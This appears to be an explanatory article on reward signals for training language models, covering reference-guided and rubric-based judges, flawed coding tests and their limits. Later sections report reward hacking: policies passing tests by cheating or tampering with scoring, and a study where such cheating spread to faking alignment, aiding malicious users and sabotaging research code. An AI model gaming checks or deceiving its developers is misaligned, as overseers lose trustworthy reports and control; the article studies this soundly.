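Llama's AlpacaEval score rose by 48.1 points, of which imitation accounts for 28.9, self-judgement for 13.6, and showing the judge the references for 5.6. The quality of the references also mattered. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote them, the full procedure reached only 44.4% on AlpacaEval, though it still reached 58.3% on Arena-Hard.

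This training used no new human preferences, but it relied on a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, to write the reference answers. Any human judgements that shaped DeepSeek-V3 could influence the policy through those answers. A developer of the strongest model would have no better model to use and might have to pay people to write the references. Good responses can also be penalised for differing from the reference. The judge's prompt discouraged content beyond the reference, so a response could score lower for including a useful warning that DeepSeek-V3 had left out.

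### Writing down what counts

Developers can also give the judge a rubric instead of an example. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics keep judges from favoring responses for their style. The study used 150 samples, 50 each for misleading length, formatting and tone, and measured how often nine judges chose the right response. The table shows the accuracy of five of the judges before and after they received a rubric.

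| | Length | Formatting | Tone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 62% → 78% | 50% → 76% | 50% → 70% | 54% → 75% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 58% → 82% | 50% → 78% | 48% → 80% | 52% → 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% → 68% | 28% → 74% | 50% → 82% | 36% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56% → 76% | 46% → 82% | 48% → 94% | 50% → 84% |
| RM-R1, a reward model | 58% → 78% | 34% → 50% | 50% → 66% | 47% → 65% |

Without a rubric, no judge averaged more than 54%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did clearly worse than guessing on length and formatting, so training on its verdicts would have encouraged those faults. Rubrics helped every judge with every kind of fault. With only 50 samples per kind, a score near 50% could be off by about 14 points either way, but most of the gains from rubrics are larger than that.

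Even with a rubric, the best judge chose wrongly in 16% of cases, and a policy in training could learn to exploit whatever the rubric leaves out.

Like written principles, rubrics are annotation-free only when they are general. If an expert has to write separate criteria for each prompt, that is still annotation, and it may take longer than choosing between two responses. A language model can write the criteria instead, but they then reflect that model's judgement of what makes a good answer.

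### Checks that give the wrong result

A compiler stays equally reliable as the policy improves, but developers usually reward the policy for writing programs that pass tests. Someone has to choose those tests, and passing them is a proxy for doing what the user asked.

Tests can reject correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that ask a model to fix real software problems. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The audited tasks were unusually hard for models, so the rate for the whole set may be much lower, but those 82 alone make up 16% of it. A policy trained on such tasks would get no reward for a correct fix and might learn to guess requirements that the task never stated.

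Bad work can also pass tests. A policy may write code that handles only the tested cases, or interfere with the process that computes the score. GRPO then gives the cheating response the same advantage as an honest success. If two of eight rollouts solve a task honestly, one cheats and five fail, the three that pass each receive an advantage of 1.29. If the task is harder and only the cheating response passes, its advantage is 2.65, so training encourages cheating most on tasks that are too hard for the policy to solve honestly.

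A model's evaluation score can depend heavily on whether evaluators notice cheating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and at over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR did not consider either figure robust.

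Developers can hide some of the tests, prevent the policy from accessing the scoring code and inspect successful responses for signs of cheating. Each measure makes known exploits harder, as Baldo and colleagues' penalties did for a learned reward model. But inspection requires a human or language-model judge, which brings back the weaknesses the automatic check was supposed to avoid.

### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

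In November 2025, Anthropic reported that when a policy learns to exploit coding tests, the damage can spread well beyond coding. Its researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either through specially written documents or through the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in some of the company's real coding environments, where such cheating was possible.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding exercises. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage research code, although it was not rewarded for any of these behaviours.

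Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. The researchers found three measures that worked better: preventing the cheating itself, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. With the third measure, called inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to the wider misbehaviour.

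The success of inoculation prompting suggests that the model learned from how the prompt presented its behaviour, as well as from the behaviour itself. Cheating against the developers' wishes may have strengthened a general tendency to act against them, while permitted cheating did not. This explanation fits the results but is hard to test directly. It also means that the effect of an automatic reward can depend on the prompt's wording, even when the check involves no judge.

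The study shows that a flawed check on one narrow skill can affect a model's honesty and harmlessness, which the check wasn't meant to measure. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces the same effect, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the exploits.

### How much of alignment can be checked

Even a flawless check covers only part of what people want from an assistant. For example, developers can check some aspects of honesty by comparing factual claims with reliable records and, on questions with known answers, by testing whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. But a response can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true, and the records may not show what a particular reader needed to know.

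Harmlessness depends more on context. A program can confirm that an agent didn't delete a user's files in a test environment, but not whether someone who asks about a poison is a worried parent or intends to use it. Absolute Zero gives a small example of what such checks can miss. Zhao and colleagues noticed that their Llama model occasionally produced worrying chains of thought, which they called an "uh-oh moment". Python could still grade the model's answers accurately, because the reward didn't depend on the reasoning behind them. The observation doesn't establish that the training caused those thoughts.

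Tact may be the hardest of the three to check. The same blunt remark can help one writer and discourage another, and a new reader's reaction can't be checked against a compiler or existing text. A judge with a rubric can penalise insults and needless criticism, but whether a particular response was kind is still a matter of judgement.

Yu and colleagues surveyed studies in which language models generate their own training tasks, as in Absolute Zero, and found them concentrated in areas with verifiable answers. They propose ways to generate more varied tasks and better rewards for creative writing and scientific discovery, but these are mostly plans for future research. The value of a scientific idea may become clear only after long experiments, too late to use as a reward for each response.

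References and rubrics are the most promising of these methods for open-ended requests because they give a judge information it didn't have, but their benefits are uneven. When Shi and colleagues split the test prompts by type, references clearly helped both models with coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, Llama gained considerably but Qwen gained less. Shi and colleagues suspect that a model needs more extensive post-training to use a reference well when many different answers would be good.
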